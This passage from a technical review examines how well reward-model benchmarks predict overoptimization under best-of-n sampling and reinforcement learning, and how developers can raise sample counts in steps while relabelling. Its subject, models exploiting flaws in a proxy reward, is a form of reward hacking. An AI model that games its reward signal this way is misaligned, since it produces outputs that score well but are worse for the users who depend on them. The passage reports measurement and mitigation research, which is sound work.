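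Measuring γ took more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a smaller test that would predict it. The original RewardBench design for mathematics, which compares human-written solutions with wrong ones from GPT-4, explained at most 3% of the variation in γ. One problem was that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well or badly for reasons unrelated to correctness. A design that compared three right answers with three wrong ones, all from a variety of models, explained 84% to 94% of the variation.

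The choice of domain matters too. In another test with nine reward models, the same researchers found that higher safety scores on RM-Bench were strongly associated with lower safety under best-of-16.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with the average accuracy of all 32. They did this for 65 combinations of reward model and task, using answers released by Frick and colleagues. The top four were less accurate than average in six combinations, all of them in coding. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With InternLM2-7B, accuracy was below that of a single answer from the second sample on, and best-of-32 was 17 points worse.

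The researchers used half of the prompts to detect such cases and choose a limit on n, then tested that limit on the other half. In the six bad cases, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 samples. They compared warning signs by AUC, the chance that a case where a limit helps gets a higher risk score than a case where it doesn't. The AUC was 0.983 for their measure of top answers and 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy, too close to tell which is better. A measure that used only the spread of the top scores, without any labels, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

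Ordinary accuracy may have done so well because some of these failures were obvious. In the 2024 data, InternLM2-7B scored the right program above a wrong one only 44% of the time, although its average over all five tasks was 60%. A developer who checked accuracy separately for each domain would have caught this without a best-of-k curve. The curve is more useful when a reward model is accurate overall but wrong about the responses it scores highest. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a proxy with 83% accuracy was still overoptimized.

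### Predicting reinforcement learning

The results for reinforcement learning are much less consistent.

| Study | Reward models | Training method | Measurement | Relationship with true quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | RewardBench 2 score | Similar results for scores from 49.8 to 68.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | PPO | γ, measured with best-of-n | r² above 0.7 |
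| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 | RLOO | Accuracy on the training prompts | Correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |

(RLOO, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt.)

The flat result in the first row applies to reward models that matched the chatbot. When a reward model came from a different base model or had learned from different prompts, the trained chatbot was much worse, and some of the benchmark's top reward models failed to improve it at all. Malik and colleagues found the same limitation in other benchmarks and recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that model. Because they reported each run's best checkpoint, their figures compare peak performance but don't show how soon each run peaked, which a developer would need to know to set a stopping rule.

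An accurate reward model can also give a signal too weak to teach anything. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two accuracy levels, there is a pair of reward models in which the more accurate one improves true quality far more slowly. The slower one gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the model being trained currently produces. For example, a reward model that scores every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 has perfect accuracy, but the difference in reward is tiny.

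*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* revises the accuracy measure to ignore some mistakes. If a bad answer scores above a good one but still below the model's current average, training generally won't make the bad answer more likely, so the revised measure doesn't count the error. Across four language models, the revised measure usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with those results also stayed below 0.4.

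Best-of-n tests can miss problems that matter in training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for coding agents. Choosing the best of several attempts raised the success rate by 4.7% with one and 4.5% with the other. As training rewards, the first gave steady improvement and the second led to a collapse. The first had an AUC 0.095 higher for separating successful attempts from failed ones, and its calibration error was a third as large. Best-of-n depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning also responds to the scores of ordinary attempts and the size of the differences. The comparison covers only two early reward models, so it can't establish whether AUC or calibration error predicted the collapse.

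Rafailov and colleagues also found little or no relationship between a DPO-trained model's accuracy as an implicit reward model and its win rate. IPO, a related method, showed a weak relationship that disappeared among models of the same size.

Other results are more encouraging. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive relationship in simulated robotics between reward models' accuracy on held-out recordings and performance after reinforcement learning. Its reward models predicted a known signal from the simulator, a more clearly defined target than human preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models account for individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

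The benchmark design that matched γ most closely was not the best predictor of PPO results either. Kim and colleagues found that a design with an r² near 0.9 for γ reached 0.74 for PPO results, while another design reached 0.83 for PPO. They suggest using γ to check a benchmark rather than as the goal.

### Raising the pressure in steps

A circular problem underlies these mixed results. A developer can learn how a proxy behaves under strong optimization only by optimizing strongly against it and then paying for true labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this makes the evaluation expensive, noisy and dependent on the training method. Human approval also usually supplies both the training signal and the final judgment, so the two can share the same errors.

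For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues calculate how much a smaller test can miss. If the proxy's errors lie entirely within the top share δ of scores, they can change average quality by at most

1 − (1−δ)ⁿ

of the full quality range. Errors confined to the top 0.1% can shift the result by no more than 3% of the range at n = 32, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. A pool of 32 labelled answers per prompt could therefore look excellent and still be useless for choosing n = 1,000. In one simulation, quality was still rising at 512 samples even though the errors were of a kind that must eventually bring it back to the level of random selection.

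A developer can increase n gradually and judge the selected answers at every step. Doubling n at most doubles the rate of unacceptable answers. Best-of-2n returns the higher-scoring of two independent best-of-n winners, so its answer can be unacceptable only if at least one of those winners is. If 2% of best-of-16 answers are unacceptable, at most 4% of best-of-32 answers are. If the 2% were instead measured on single answers, the rate at n = 32 could be as high as 48%. These limits depend on the true rate, so a developer should start from an upper estimate of it.

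Labelling also requires few judgments per prompt. When a developer doubles the sample count from n to 2n, the winner changes half the time, and only a new winner needs judging. Covering every doubling from 1 to 256 takes an average of five judgments per prompt, compared with 256 for judging the whole pool, as HedgeTune's calibration set does. With 1,000 prompts, if the new winner changes the verdict on 10% of them, the standard error of the change in success rate is about one percentage point.

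Gui and colleagues recommend stopping at the first extra sample that fails to help, which gives the best n when performance has a single peak as n increases. But one step without improvement might be noise, and judging a few hundred more prompts at that step is safer than continuing to double n in the hope of a recovery.

The number of steps sets no equivalent limit in reinforcement learning, because one update can make a rare output many times more likely. The χ² bound from the section on KL budgets still applies with the current checkpoint as the reference model. If the next checkpoint's mean density ratio relative to the current one is 1.1, its average error is at most 5% above the root-mean-square error on the current checkpoint's outputs. The developer has to measure the root-mean-square error again before the next step, because the bound covers only the average error and the squared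 error may have grown faster. *Chasing the Tail* describes regular fresh feedback as the standard remedy for overoptimization, but says it is costly and slow.

There is some evidence that errors at one level of optimization pressure predict errors at the next. In the 2022 experiment, the best-of-n curve fitted up to 6 nats remained accurate up to 10 nats, though the experiment used a gold model and unusually clean labels. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that best-of-n measurements can also help rank reward models for PPO, but it doesn't show that the two methods peak at corresponding points. The two coding reward models with nearly equal best-of-k gains are a reason not to assume that they do.

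Average scores can miss the start of a problem, because a difference confined to the highest rewards barely moves the average but has a large effect on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the entire score distributions of their proxies and the gold model every 300 training steps. A developer who relabels in steps could likewise collect extra judgments on each checkpoint's highest-scoring outputs and check whether the proxy's error on them is growing.

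The best way to divide the labels depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that, with a fixed budget, labeling more answers per prompt improved predictions of post-training results more than adding prompts did. This is useful for choosing between reward models, but spreading the labels over many prompts is still better for deciding whether to double n again with a reward model already in use.
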